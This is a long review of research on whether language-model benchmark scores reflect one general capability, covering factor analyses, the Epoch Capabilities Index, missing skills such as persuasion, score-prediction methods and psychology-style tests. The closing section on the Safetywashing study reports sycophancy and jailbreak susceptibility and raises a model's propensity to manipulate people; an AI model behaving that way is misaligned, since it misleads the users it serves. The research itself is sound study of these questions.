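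Post-training (training after the initial learning from text) shows a different pattern. The chat format is associated with a large gain in instruction following and a loss in soft reasoning. A model's label as a chat model has separate effects, and the two labels often apply together. When their coefficients are added, a chat model in chat format is 1.84 units higher on instruction following and 1.21 lower on soft reasoning than a model of the same size with no post-training, but almost the same on the general factor (0.08 lower).

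Hardy and colleagues suggest that techniques for making models follow instructions may slightly impair flexible reasoning. Their estimate for instruction following is very stable across sets of questions (reliability 0.99), but their estimate for soft reasoning is much less stable (0.47). The data are also observational, because developers choose which models to tune. The people who upload models supply the labels, and a chat format might lower scores on MuSR without any loss of reasoning ability. Burnell and colleagues found a similar trade-off between different skills, which makes it more likely that tuning can move skills in opposite directions, but neither study shows that tuning caused the changes.

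The separate factors matter most near the top of the ranking. Ranking models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average gives a similar order overall (rank correlation 0.86). About 90 percent of the models in the leaderboard's top 1 percent stay in the top 10 percent, but only one model stays in the top 1 percent.

### Whether the general factor is only model size

Model size strongly affects the general factor, so the factor might be little more than a proxy for size. Kearns (2025) argues for this view in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The thesis covers 4,395 models from the same leaderboard and splits BIG-Bench Hard into 19 subtasks, such as detecting sarcasm, counting objects and tracking objects as they are shuffled.

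In Kearns's study, an ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor with 72 percent of the communal variance (the variance that the factors explain together). Kearns then transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, and included each model's size in the analysis. With both changes, the analysis instead gave three factors, with 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory, a proxy for scale.

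The results do not support such a strong conclusion. When the analysis used the transformation without information about size, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 percent, so the transformation produced the split. Kearns also allowed the factors to correlate, which means a general tendency can remain in the correlations between them even when no single factor dominates.

Model size doesn't explain most of the positive correlation between subtasks either. The average rank correlation was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts. Size accounted for 47 percent of the variance in the original dominant factor.

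Kearns also tested how well three methods predict new results. For each subtask in turn, he estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18, used the lowest-scoring 80 percent of models to learn how those capabilities relate to the missing subtask, and predicted the scores of the top 20 percent on it. His own hybrid method had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing scaling-law method that uses principal components as capabilities and 3.56 for a formula based on model size alone.

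The hybrid had a lower error than the principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). About 70 percent of the gap in average error came from one subtask about sequences of events. The size formula had a much larger error, which is further evidence that benchmark scores contain information about capability that parameter counts lack.

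Hardy and colleagues found almost no reliable factor for BIG-Bench Hard as a whole, but Kearns found several factors inside it. These results are compatible because a benchmark that mixes different skills can have several factors among its parts and still add little to the general factor when researchers treat it as one test.

### Eight skills and their names

A wider range of tasks leaves room for more factors. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *IQ Test for LLMs*, ran 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors that they required to be uncorrelated. They asked language models to suggest names from the tasks with the highest loadings and then edited the suggestions. The eight skills are:

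1. general language understanding;
2. fine-grained entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and bias;
3. reading and summarising long documents;
4. truthful answers that follow instructions;
5. specialist knowledge;
6. social and ethical judgement;
7. faithful summaries and numerical precision;
8. graduate-level reasoning.

Some of the factors' names fit their tests better than others. The document factor has high loadings for eight tasks that all involve reading passages. But the specialist-knowledge factor has its highest loading, 0.84, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and also includes a test of grade-school arithmetic. The MMLU subject exams belong mainly to the entailment factor. These mixtures suggest that some factors reflect the tests' format or difficulty, or which models had trained on similar material, as much as they reflect a distinct skill.

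The eight factors that Maimon and colleagues found were fairly stable. When they removed a random 30 percent of the models, every factor reappeared within 14 degrees of its original direction. Removing any one task turned the factors by at most 2.4 degrees. The number of factors was less certain, because it came from conventional cut-offs. With six or seven factors instead of eight, the least important ones merged or turned by more than 43 degrees.

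The factors' stability doesn't count against a general factor here, because uncorrelated factors can split a general tendency between them, as the coding and reading factors do in the four-test example. Maimon and colleagues emphasise how much the benchmarks overlap, and how few dimensions are needed to describe them, in the published version of their study, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2026).

A better test of whether skills are separate is whether they predict different things outside the battery. Maimon and colleagues compared 13 models' scores on each skill with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. Language understanding, entailment and specialist knowledge had rank correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 with the ratings. Graduate-level reasoning, precision and instruction following had correlations of 0.29 or less. Thirteen models are too few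 to establish each difference, but we would expect this pattern if users' preferences depended on some skills more than others.

Results on safety benchmarks may also reflect several factors. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* sorts these benchmarks into three clusters and finds no single dimension of safety. The benchmarks measure what models tend to do as well as what they can do, so the clusters are weaker evidence about the structure of capability.

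### Four axes for models and people

The case for more than one dimension is clearest when people take the tests too. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, whoever has the higher capability has the higher expected score on every benchmark. But most people solve nearly all the abstract visual puzzles in ARC-AGI, on which many models do poorly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, skilled people without specialist training get 22 percent, less than the 25 percent expected from guessing, while the best model gets 95 percent. Because people rank above models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions, the formula cannot fit both rankings with one capability score per test taker, whatever difficulties and slopes it gives the benchmarks.

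A four-axis extension of the index, from September 2026, gives each test taker four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has a weight for every ability, and the expected score is

guessing rate + (1 − guessing rate) × σ(weighted sum of abilities − difficulty).

Because the abilities are added together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

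- *fluid intelligence*, for abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI;
- *scientific knowledge and reasoning*, for science exams and advanced mathematics;
- *agentic capabilities*, for long tasks such as software work;
- *legacy question answering*, for older tests that recent models have mostly not taken.

By the main estimates, the leading models had passed every group of people on scientific knowledge, including committees of experts. They had probably passed average people on fluid intelligence but were still behind experts. They were just reaching the level of skilled people without specialist training on agentic capabilities.

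The researchers compared the four axes with a single axis by checking how well each predicted scores left out of the fit. The four-axis version was better by about 1,000 points, with a margin of error of 33. This large improvement does not show that four axes are needed to describe differences between models alone, because the comparison included human test takers and the puzzles that people find easy, which a single axis is bound to get wrong.

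The solution also depends on assumptions, because the data fill only 6 percent of the table of test takers and benchmarks. An average test taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced two different sets of axes. The researchers therefore required experts to be at least as good as skilled non-specialists on every axis, and committees at least as good as their members. Even then, the runs produced the same axes only after the researchers added a mild expectation that each release in a model series improves on the last. These assumptions also improved the predictions by about 107 points. But because the expectation of improvement is built into the analysis, the results are not independent evidence that successive releases improve.

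Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently while fitting the scores equally well. The largest difference was on agentic capabilities, the axis closest to the skills that bear on power. Those four runs placed the human groups an average of 2.71 units lower on that axis than the other six did, which meant the leading models were about to overtake every human group. In the other six runs, the leading models were not expected to pass committees of experts until mid-2027.

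## What the test batteries leave out

A factor analysis can only describe the tests that researchers put into it. Suppose nine benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.8, and a tenth test measures a skill, such as persuasion, that is unrelated to all nine. The first component of the nine benchmarks has a variance of 1 + 8 × 0.8 = 7.4, which is 82 percent of their total variance of 9. Adding the persuasion test leaves this component unchanged and raises the total variance to 10, so the component's share falls to 74 percent. It still dominates the battery, but a model's score on it gives no information about how persuasive the model is.

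The other results of the analysis give only weak evidence that persuasion is a separate skill. The persuasion test has zero weight in the first component and forms its own component, with a variance of 1. Ten unrelated tests would usually produce a second component slightly larger than that by chance, so a researcher using parallel analysis would tend to treat persuasion as noise. Adding a second persuasion test that correlated at 0.8 with the first would make the skill easier to detect, because the two would share a component with a variance of 1.8. If the battery has no persuasion test, the first component explains 82 percent of the variance and the results give no sign that a skill is missing.

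### What the batteries contain

The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on one of the broadest batteries. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks behind the current index, which covers 264 models. By subject, they divide roughly as follows:

| Kind of task | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on knowledge, reading and common sense | 17 | MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam |
| Programming and AI engineering | 11 | SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
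| Mathematics | 8 | FrontierMath, GSM8K |
| Computer use, research and office work by agents | 7 | OSWorld, The Agent Company |
| Games and abstract puzzles | 6 | Chess Puzzles, ARC-AGI-2 |
| Hacking | 2 | Cybench, ExploitBench |
| Understanding images | 2 | GeoBench, VPCT |
| Creative writing | 1 | Lech Mazur Writing |
| Subject unclear from the name | 5 | LMCA, DTBench |
| Persuasion, negotiation, covert action, leadership or physical work | 0 | |

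The first four kinds make up 43 of the 59. A few benchmarks test skills close to the missing ones. PIQA consists of written questions about physical common sense, and VPCT tests whether a model understands the physics in a picture, but neither requires a model to move anything.

The narrower batteries, Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests and Hardy and colleagues' six benchmarks, cover none of the missing skills. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected scores on 133 benchmarks, including some on safety and human preference, but most of the scores come from mathematics, coding, agent work and knowledge. The human-preference benchmarks are the closest in that collection to a persuasion test, but they record which of two answers people like better, not whether an answer changes anyone's mind.

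A skill such as hacking can be missing from a battery even when tests of it exist. The general index has "almost no cybersecurity benchmarks", according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, so Epoch added 34 to build a separate hacking index. Adding those 34 to the general index would raise hacking from 2 of 59 benchmarks to 36 of 93, and "general capability" would mean something rather different. The current mix is no more natural than that one. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. They also think their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

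### How tests and models are selected

Cost and ease of grading explain many of the gaps. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, and Ho and colleagues require these to be easy to run. Scores must also lie between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks that use Elo ratings, in which contestants gain points by beating one another. A negotiation contest would naturally produce such ratings.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual recipe as text-only tasks with easily graded answers that human experts can complete in several hours. Epoch considers this recipe obsolete because models now do so well on such tests. Tasks only slightly outside the recipe can still be hard for models. When Epoch's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA kit and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears, the best models scored around 40 percent.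 For work that is hard to grade, Epoch suggests using contests and journals in which people already judge one another's work. For example, the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions.

A shared test format can also strengthen the general factor. If every test rewards short, checkable answers, a model that has learned to give such answers will score higher on all of them. Part of the correlation between a science exam and a mathematics exam may come from this, and that part would not carry over to a negotiation.

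Some designers choose tasks because current models fail at them. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, states its design principle as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI". Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes a set of trick questions about everyday situations, written to challenge the models of the time, and reports that nine people who tried some of them averaged 84 percent. Burnham suspects, in his Epoch AI analysis, that benchmarks on which the top models do badly attract more attention. Choosing tasks this way could weaken or strengthen the general factor. Tests aimed at the leading models' weak points should correlate less with other tests, but as models improve, any test that starts near zero will rise along with everything else.

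Tests that are too easy or too hard also hide skills, because models' scores on them barely vary. Suppose a pass-or-fail test depends only on the general factor, which follows a bell curve. If half the models pass, the test correlates with the factor at 0.80. If 98 percent pass, the correlation falls to 0.35, and if all of them pass, there is no variation left to analyse. A weak loading can therefore result from a test's difficulty alone. The correlation also falls when nearly all models fail, and a dangerous skill that no model has yet acquired will not appear as a factor at all.

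Epoch AI's one-dimensional index includes ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and SimpleBench, even though tests that people find easy and models find hard fit a single scale badly. But the index ranks only AI models, which hides the misfit about as well as dropping those tests would. The misfit is clearest when people take the tests too, as in the four-axis version of the index.

The choice of models matters as much as the choice of tests. Ho and colleagues avoided systems that developers had heavily optimised for one benchmark, such as the many agents built specifically for SWE-bench Verified. This was reasonable, because such systems rarely have scores on other tests and would distort the scale. But specialists are the systems most likely to be excellent at one thing and poor at the rest. AlphaGo, which played the board game Go better than any human, could not have taken a reading test. A general factor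 found among generalist models shows little about whether a developer could build a specialist in hacking or persuasion.

### What happens when analysts fill the gaps

Most pairs of models and benchmarks have no score. The table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos analysed covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and scores fill 23 percent of its cells. Before they removed models and benchmarks with few results, under 8 percent of the cells were filled.

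Analysts often fill in missing scores with predictions based on a few dimensions, which can make a test look more general than it is. Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.5 with the general factor. If three quarters of the scores are missing, and an analyst replaces each with the best prediction from the factor, the correlation rises to 0.76. Filling in scores need not create a correlation where none exists, because if the test is unrelated to the factor, the best prediction for every model is the average score.

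Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that two dimensions are enough to describe their table, because two gave the smallest error when they hid known scores and predicted them. But with so little data, each extra dimension must be estimated from few scores and can add more noise than information. The number of dimensions that predicts best is therefore not a measure of how many abilities models have.

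Their second argument uses smaller tables with no missing scores, in which two components always explain more than 90 percent of the variance. The table with the most models has 42 but only four benchmarks, and the table with 13 benchmarks has only six models. Six models allow at most five components, and the first two would explain roughly two thirds of the variance even if the scores were random.

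The positive correlations are better supported. All 133 benchmarks have the same sign on the first component of the completed table, and 131 still correlated positively with that component when Zeng and Papailiopoulos used only reported scores.

### How many dimensions a battery can reveal

Wang (2026) explains in *The Evaluation Blind Spot* that *n* models can differ along at most *n* − 1 independent dimensions, just as two points define a line and three define a plane. A battery of *k* benchmarks can reveal at most *k* of these dimensions, so six benchmarks cannot reveal a seventh, however many models are tested.

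Overlap between benchmarks lowers the number further. Wang measures it with the effective number of dimensions,

d = k² / Σλ²,

where the λ are the variances of the components of *k* standardised tests. If one component holds all the variance, *d* is 1, and if all components are equal, *d* is *k*. For the nine benchmarks in the earlier example, *d* is 1.5. Adding the unrelated persuasion test raises it only to 1.8, although the battery now measures two entirely separate things.

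| Battery | Benchmarks | *d*, all models | *d*, top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, later version | 6 | 1.88 | 2.86 |
| Both versions of that leaderboard | 12 | 2.11 | 4.80 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 2.63 | 4.74 |
| Epoch AI's data | 31 | 7.12 | 5.71 |

On the first three batteries, *d* rises when the analysis covers only the better models, as expected from range restriction. Wang interprets this to mean that further dimensions become visible once the gap between weak and strong models is removed. Some of the rise is probably noise, because *d* counts measurement error as well as real skills. The top half of LiveBench, which has only 19 models, had no components larger than chance would produce, while the top half of the twelve-benchmark battery had two.

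The 7.12 figure is also probably too high. Wang filled the gaps in Epoch's data with each benchmark's average, which weakens the correlations between benchmarks, whereas filling them with predictions strengthens them. If half the scores on each of two benchmarks are missing at random, replacing them with averages cuts a correlation of 0.8 to 0.4. Wang calls the 7.12 estimate indicative, not definitive.

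Nobody knows how many dimensions lie outside the batteries. For the twelve-benchmark data, Wang estimated the true number of dimensions in three ways and got 184, 6 and 2. The highest estimate exceeds 147, the maximum number of dimensions along which 148 models can vary. If benchmarks pointed in random directions and all dimensions were equally important, a battery with *d* = 4.8 would capture on average 80 percent of the variation in capability with 6 dimensions, but only 3 percent with 184.

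Wang also works out how much two models with identical scores could still differ. The derivation treats each model's capabilities as a solid shape without dents, and each benchmark as a measurement of the shape's width in one direction. Within the dimensions that the battery covers, the largest possible hidden difference shrinks in proportion to

m^(−1/(d − 1)),

where *m* is the number of benchmarks. Halving it takes four times as many benchmarks if *d* is 3 and sixteen times as many if *d* is 5. In the dimensions that the battery does not cover, more benchmarks of the same kind do not reduce the possible difference at all. This second result hardly depends on the geometry. In the nine-plus-one example, a hundred more mathematics tests would still leave persuasion unmeasured.

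Other parts of Wang's argument are weaker. Wang estimates a 38 to 49 percent chance that hidden skills would reverse the order of the top two models, and calls this a lower bound on the grounds that the chance is smallest when hidden ability is spread evenly over all dimensions. But in a simulation in the paper's appendix, the chance is largest with an even spread, at 78 percent, and ranges from 0 to 71 percent in the other cases.

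A more informative result comes from comparing the leaderboard's six older benchmarks with its six newer ones. Among the top-half models, the first component of one set correlated at only 0.27 with the first component of the other. This is weaker evidence than it looks that each set has its own general factor, because Wang chose these models by their average over all twelve benchmarks. A model that was weak on one set had to be strong on the other to qualify, which lowers the correlation. If scores follow a bell curve, this selection alone would reduce a correlation of about 0.65 to 0.27. Scores on the two sets are probably moderately correlated across all models and much less correlated among the better ones.

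### Whether models and tests are fair samples

The ADeLe Team, which evaluates AI systems, argues that factor analysis needs two things that AI research lacks: a stable population and a diverse set of tests. The structure of human abilities changes little over time, but developers replace AI models every few months. A capability that most models of one generation share, or that most of them lack, explains little of the variance and so does not appear as a factor. It may appear in the next generation if only some models have it. Psychologists took decades to assemble a diverse set of tests for people.

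The team blames these two problems for most of the disagreement over the number of factors. Ilić found one, Burnham two, and Burnell and colleagues three. Sampling surely contributes, but so does the choice of rotation. The team also thinks it inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three capabilities while describing their abilities as uneven. This objection is weaker, because models can have marked strengths and weaknesses even when there is a strong general factor.

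ADeLe instead defines the capabilities in advance. Its first version has 18, including reasoning, attention, comprehension and several kinds of knowledge. A rubric rates how much of each capability a question demands, and a model's results at each level of demand give its profile. A capability that every model has still shows up in the profiles, because the scale is based on the questions and not on differences between models. For 15 models, the profiles predicted success on questions from unfamiliar tasks with an AUC between 0.73 and 0.85, where guessing gives 0.5.

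A benchmark's name is also a poor guide to what it measures. The team used the rubric to compare the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to test with those they required. The overlap was at most 40 percent, and for nine benchmarks it was zero. An audit by name, like the one of Epoch's list above, can therefore miss skills that a benchmark tests incidentally.

Researchers can define a capability in advance and still have few questions that test it. The team's plots of success against demand use roughly 300 questions each for verbal expression and understanding other minds, but about 7,000 for knowledge of applied sciences. The first two are among the abilities a persuader would need most.

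### What the agreement between categories can show

Epoch answers the complaint about narrow batteries by pointing out that benchmarks from different categories correlate almost as highly as those from the same category. If changing the subject lowers the correlation so little, a skill with no benchmark may well correlate with the tested skills too.

The reply has some force, because it is based on a real comparison between subjects. But Epoch AI used only four categories (mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other"), and all of them had passed through similar filters for cost and grading. The median correlation fell from 0.79 within categories to 0.68 between them. That drop shows how much the correlation weakens between, say, mathematics and coding, but gives little idea of how much it would weaken between coding and a conversation with a suspicious stranger. Even within Epoch's pool, the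 benchmarks' correlations with the overall index ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, although each benchmark had helped to determine the index.

All of the roughly 15 benchmarks in Epoch's comparison correlate positively with the index, but a sample that small can miss exceptions. Even if Epoch had drawn 15 benchmarks at random from all possible skills, and 18 percent of those skills had no positive link to general capability, there would still be a 5 percent chance that all 15 correlated positively. The benchmarks were not drawn at random, and most of the skills they leave out involve other people or physical objects, which make a test expensive to run and hard to grade.

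The reply therefore helps more for skills that closely resemble the tested ones. Hacking consists largely of reading and writing code, so the correlations between coding benchmarks are relevant. Planning is part of many agent tasks and games. For persuasion, leadership, covert action and physical work, the agreement between existing test categories is weak evidence, and a researcher would learn more from a few direct tests or from trying models on tasks unlike any in the battery.

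## Whether a general score predicts skills that were not tested

If a general factor reflects something that models carry from task to task, it should predict scores that were not used to estimate it. Researchers can check this by hiding a score, predicting it from the model's other scores and measuring the error. This is a harder test than variance explained, because a factor can summarise one set of benchmarks well and still predict scores on a new benchmark poorly.

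### Predicting hidden benchmark scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a program called BenchPress to predict the missing entries in their table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, which is mostly empty. It uses matrix completion, the technique behind systems that guess a customer's rating of a film from other ratings. The program works in four steps:

1. It converts each percentage score *s* to log(*s*/(100 − *s*)). On this scale, a rise from 90 to 99 percent counts as much as a rise from 50 to 92 percent.
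2. It standardises the scores on each benchmark.
3. It fits the formula: prediction = overall average + model offset + benchmark offset + *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂.
4. It converts the predictions back into percentages.

In the formula, the model offset is the gap between the model's average and the overall average, and the benchmark offset is the gap between the benchmark's average and the overall average. The two *u* values belong to the model and the two *v* values to the benchmark. The program holds the *v* values fixed while it solves for the *u* values, then does the reverse, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. A small penalty discourages extreme values.

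Suppose a model's offset is 0.8, its *u* values are 0.5 and −0.4, and a benchmark's *v* values are 0.6 and 0.5. If the overall average and the benchmark offset are 0, the prediction is 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.9. This equals a score of 71 percent if the benchmark's converted scores already had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. BenchPress uses three numbers for each model, the offset and two *u* values, although Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that two numbers largely determine a model's scores.

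In repeated tests, the program predicted a hidden half of each model's known scores, with a median error of 4.6 points. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the predictions put them in the right order 92 percent of the time. A rerun on a larger table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, gave a median error of 4.4 points.

For comparison, guessing each benchmark's average score gives a median error of about 10 points, and assuming that a model is equally far above or below average on every benchmark gives about 8. The table shows the median error as a percentage of the true score, which also allows a comparison with a one-factor method.

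| Method | Median percentage error |
|---|---|
| Benchmark's average | 15.6 |
| Model's average standing | 11.8 |
| A factor method that usually did best with one factor | 10.1 |
| BenchPress | 7.8 |

One factor thus provides roughly 70 percent of the improvement over guessing the average. The comparison is rough because the methods differ in more than the number of factors. The advantage over simple guesses also depends on the data. On scores from HELM, BenchPress had a median error of 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 for guessing each benchmark's median. On another public collection, the errors were 2.9 and 7.0 points, respectively.

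Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested whether predicting a score on one benchmark depends on having scores from others on the same subject. When they removed every benchmark in the target's category, such as all the other mathematics tests, the prediction error did not reliably change. Predictions got worse when they removed the benchmarks that correlated most strongly with the target, whatever their subject. Within this collection, then, correlation with the target matters more for prediction than shared subject matter. Most of the benchmarks have similar formats, though, so the experiment does not show that scores on them would predict skill at negotiation or physical work.

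### Five benchmarks and newly released models

If scores overlap this much, a few benchmarks should be enough to predict the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the five that best predict the others and chose GPQA Diamond (graduate science), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), Codeforces (programming contests), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles). From these five scores, BenchPress predicted models' other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. With a cheaper set of five, the median error was 4.55 points.

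Both figures make the predictions look somewhat more accurate than they are. The researchers chose the five benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error, and they counted the five known scores as predictions with zero error.

A stricter test used 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025. BenchPress predicted each model's remaining scores from a few of its own scores, chosen at random, and the scores of models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one score revealed, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten.

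The improvement from one score to five shows that a single result is a poor guide to a new model's other scores. The median error with ten scores revealed is misleadingly low, because revealed scores again count as perfect predictions and the typical model in this test had only 34 scores. With ten of 34 errors set to zero, the reported median is roughly the 29th percentile of the errors on the hidden scores. This matters less for the three models with more than 60 scores, whose errors with ten revealed were between 4.2 and 5.7 points.

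### Where the predictions fail

In all these tests, other models had already taken the benchmark whose scores BenchPress predicted. Without such results the program cannot estimate the benchmark's offset or its *v* values, so it cannot predict performance on a skill that nobody has measured. Even a few results help. In one experiment on 23 popular benchmarks, the median error was 5.8 points when the program had five models' scores on the benchmark, and 4.7 when it had twenty.

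Predictions are also worse when models' scores on a benchmark are widely spread, or when no other benchmark correlates strongly with it. Scores are hardest to predict for weak models, models that do not reason at length before answering, and models unlike any other in the table. The error for the least predictable model was about 40 times the error for the most predictable. A 90 percent prediction interval is typically 27 points wide, so the interval for a predicted score of 60 percent runs from about 46 to 74.

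Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked for each benchmark's closest match. Of 132 benchmarks, 127 had a correlation of at least 0.85 with some other benchmark, positive or negative. The weakest best matches were these:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Strength of best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMES safety suite | safe behaviour | 0.62 |
| MRCR v1 | finding details in long texts | 0.68 |
| HealthBench | medical advice | 0.79 |
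| OmniDocBench 1.5 | reading document images | 0.82 |
| ComplexFuncBench | using software functions | 0.85 |

The high correlations elsewhere are weak evidence of overlap, because some pairs of benchmarks, as in Epoch's comparison, share only five models. If a benchmark were compared with twenty unrelated ones, sharing five models with each, chance would produce at least one correlation as strong as 0.85, positive or negative, about three times in four. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give the example of a benchmark of professional work and a benchmark of web search, which correlate at 0.99, but only five leading models have been tested on both.

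The program did all of this without benchmark names, but names can improve predictions. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models and had it predict a hidden score, its median error was 4.7 points without names and 3.5 with them. GPT-5.5 may have used information about what the benchmarks test and which developers do well on them, or it may have reproduced published results from its training data.

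### From the capability index to time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures time horizons, which are further removed from a general capability score than other benchmark scores are. Ho and colleagues took the models that had both a capability score and a time horizon, and used a random 60 percent of them to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon. When they used this line to predict the time horizons of the other 40 percent, it accounted for 85 percent of the variance.

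Only about 26 models had both measurements, so the test relies on roughly ten of them. Even if the 85 percent figure is accurate, predictions in hours will still have considerable errors. If one standard deviation between models is a tenfold difference in time horizon, a typical prediction will be wrong by a factor of about 2.4.

The combined score generally predicted METR's time horizons better than individual benchmarks did. GPQA Diamond accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62 percent. FrontierMath reached 97 percent, but only about ten models had scores on it. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average time horizon, even though both it and most of METR's tasks test software work. This surprising result suggests that the single-benchmark figures are very noisy.

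The errors on individual benchmarks are not random. Claude and Gemini models have errors in opposite directions, which Ho and colleagues call weak evidence that developers optimise for different skills. In BenchPress, removing all other models from the same developer had no clear effect on the error. The two results are compatible because BenchPress also uses the model's own scores, which reveal some of its strengths in a way that a single general score does not.

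### Tests borrowed from psychology

Most of these predictions concern tasks that AI researchers commonly use. Psychological tests are a better check on generality, since their designers did not have language models in mind. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, whose analysis of 156 models found one factor with 75 percent of the variance, adapts three of them:

- Raven's matrices, in which the test taker completes a pattern of shapes;
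- a spatial memory test, which involves searching boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes needlessly;
- the Wisconsin card test, in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning.

Ten models took text and image versions of the tests. Their average scores correlated at 0.86 with their averages on eleven standard benchmarks. With only ten models, the margin of error is wide, from about 0.50 to 0.97, but the correlation is probably real.

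Scores on the image version of Raven's matrices were an exception, correlating at only 0.09 with the general average. They correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles, which could mean that abstract visual reasoning is partly separate from the general factor. But only six models had ARC-AGI-2 scores, and the study highlights the Raven's test because it was the strongest predictor of those scores. The 0.09 is also uncertain, because a true correlation as high as 0.68 could produce it in a sample of ten.

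On a hard version of the box search, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with images alone and 0.99 with both images and text. People showed no such gap on this test. A general score based mostly on text may therefore overestimate how well a model will do the same task from images.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger sample of 54 freely downloadable models from 23 families, with 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. The models took text versions of 13 psychological tests of memory, attention, social reasoning and judgement of their own accuracy. The first principal component explained 39 percent of the variance, about the share expected if every pair of tests correlated at 0.34. Range restriction is unlikely to explain this low share, because the models vary so much in size. Measurement error also explains little of it, because all but one of the tests gave consistent scores.

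The component correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. Removing the part of each score that size predicts lowered the component's share to 27 percent, so models of similar size still showed some general tendency.

Hou and colleagues then left out one family at a time. They used the remaining families to estimate how a model's score on each test relates to the first component of the other twelve tests, and predicted the left-out family's score from that relationship. The root-mean-square error was 1.56 times the standard deviation of the family averages. That is a large error, although squaring gives a few outlying scores a lot of weight.

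Adding a model's results on other tests from the same psychological group, such as working memory, reduced the prediction error by only 3 percent. That gain could be chance, since about 15 percent of random groupings of the tests did at least as well. In simulations where the groups were as distinct as they are in human data, the real grouping nearly always beat 95 percent of the random ones. The analysis could therefore probably have detected such groups, so the small gain is some evidence that human categories of ability do not fit these models well. It does not show that the general component is a good predictor.

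Some skills improve more than others as models get larger. In the Stroop test, participants name a colour while ignoring a conflicting word. Conflict raised the models' error rate by 37 percentage points, against 5 for people, but the gap was much smaller among models with at least 27 billion parameters. In another test, models had to say whether a letter matched the one two places earlier. They wrongly reported a match on 33 percent of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7 percent for people, and the larger models were no better.

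After classifying strings of letters, 37 of the 54 models always placed the same bet, however likely they were to be right. Gemma 3 27B classified 87 percent of the strings correctly but bet low every time. A rerun with different labels for the bets suggested that many models were favouring a label and ignoring the amount. Classifying well did not lead to betting well, at least in this format. Only three of the models reasoned at length before answering, and Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, so the results may not apply to the leading systems.

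### Safety properties that rise or fall with capability

An earlier paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), applied a similar idea to AI safety benchmarks, asking whether they measured anything beyond general capability. If they did not, a developer could train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety.

Ren and colleagues calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models, using the first principal component of twelve benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. This component explained 71 percent of the variance. They left the safety benchmarks out of this step so that those results could not affect the capability score. They then computed the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with every safety benchmark scored so that higher meant safer.

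| Property | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what is ethical | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −0.31 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
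| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.86 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. With 26 models, a correlation between about −0.39 and 0.39 could easily be due to chance, so the rows for Discrim-Eval, CrowS-Pairs and HarmBench show no clear link.

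Models' knowledge of what is ethical rose with capability, but several measures of their behaviour did not. Ren and colleagues suggest distinguishing what a model knows from what it tends to do, its propensity, but warn against relying on this distinction without measuring. The distinction matters for power-relevant skills because using a skill takes both knowledge and propensity. A general score might predict whether a model knows how to manipulate someone without predicting whether it will try.

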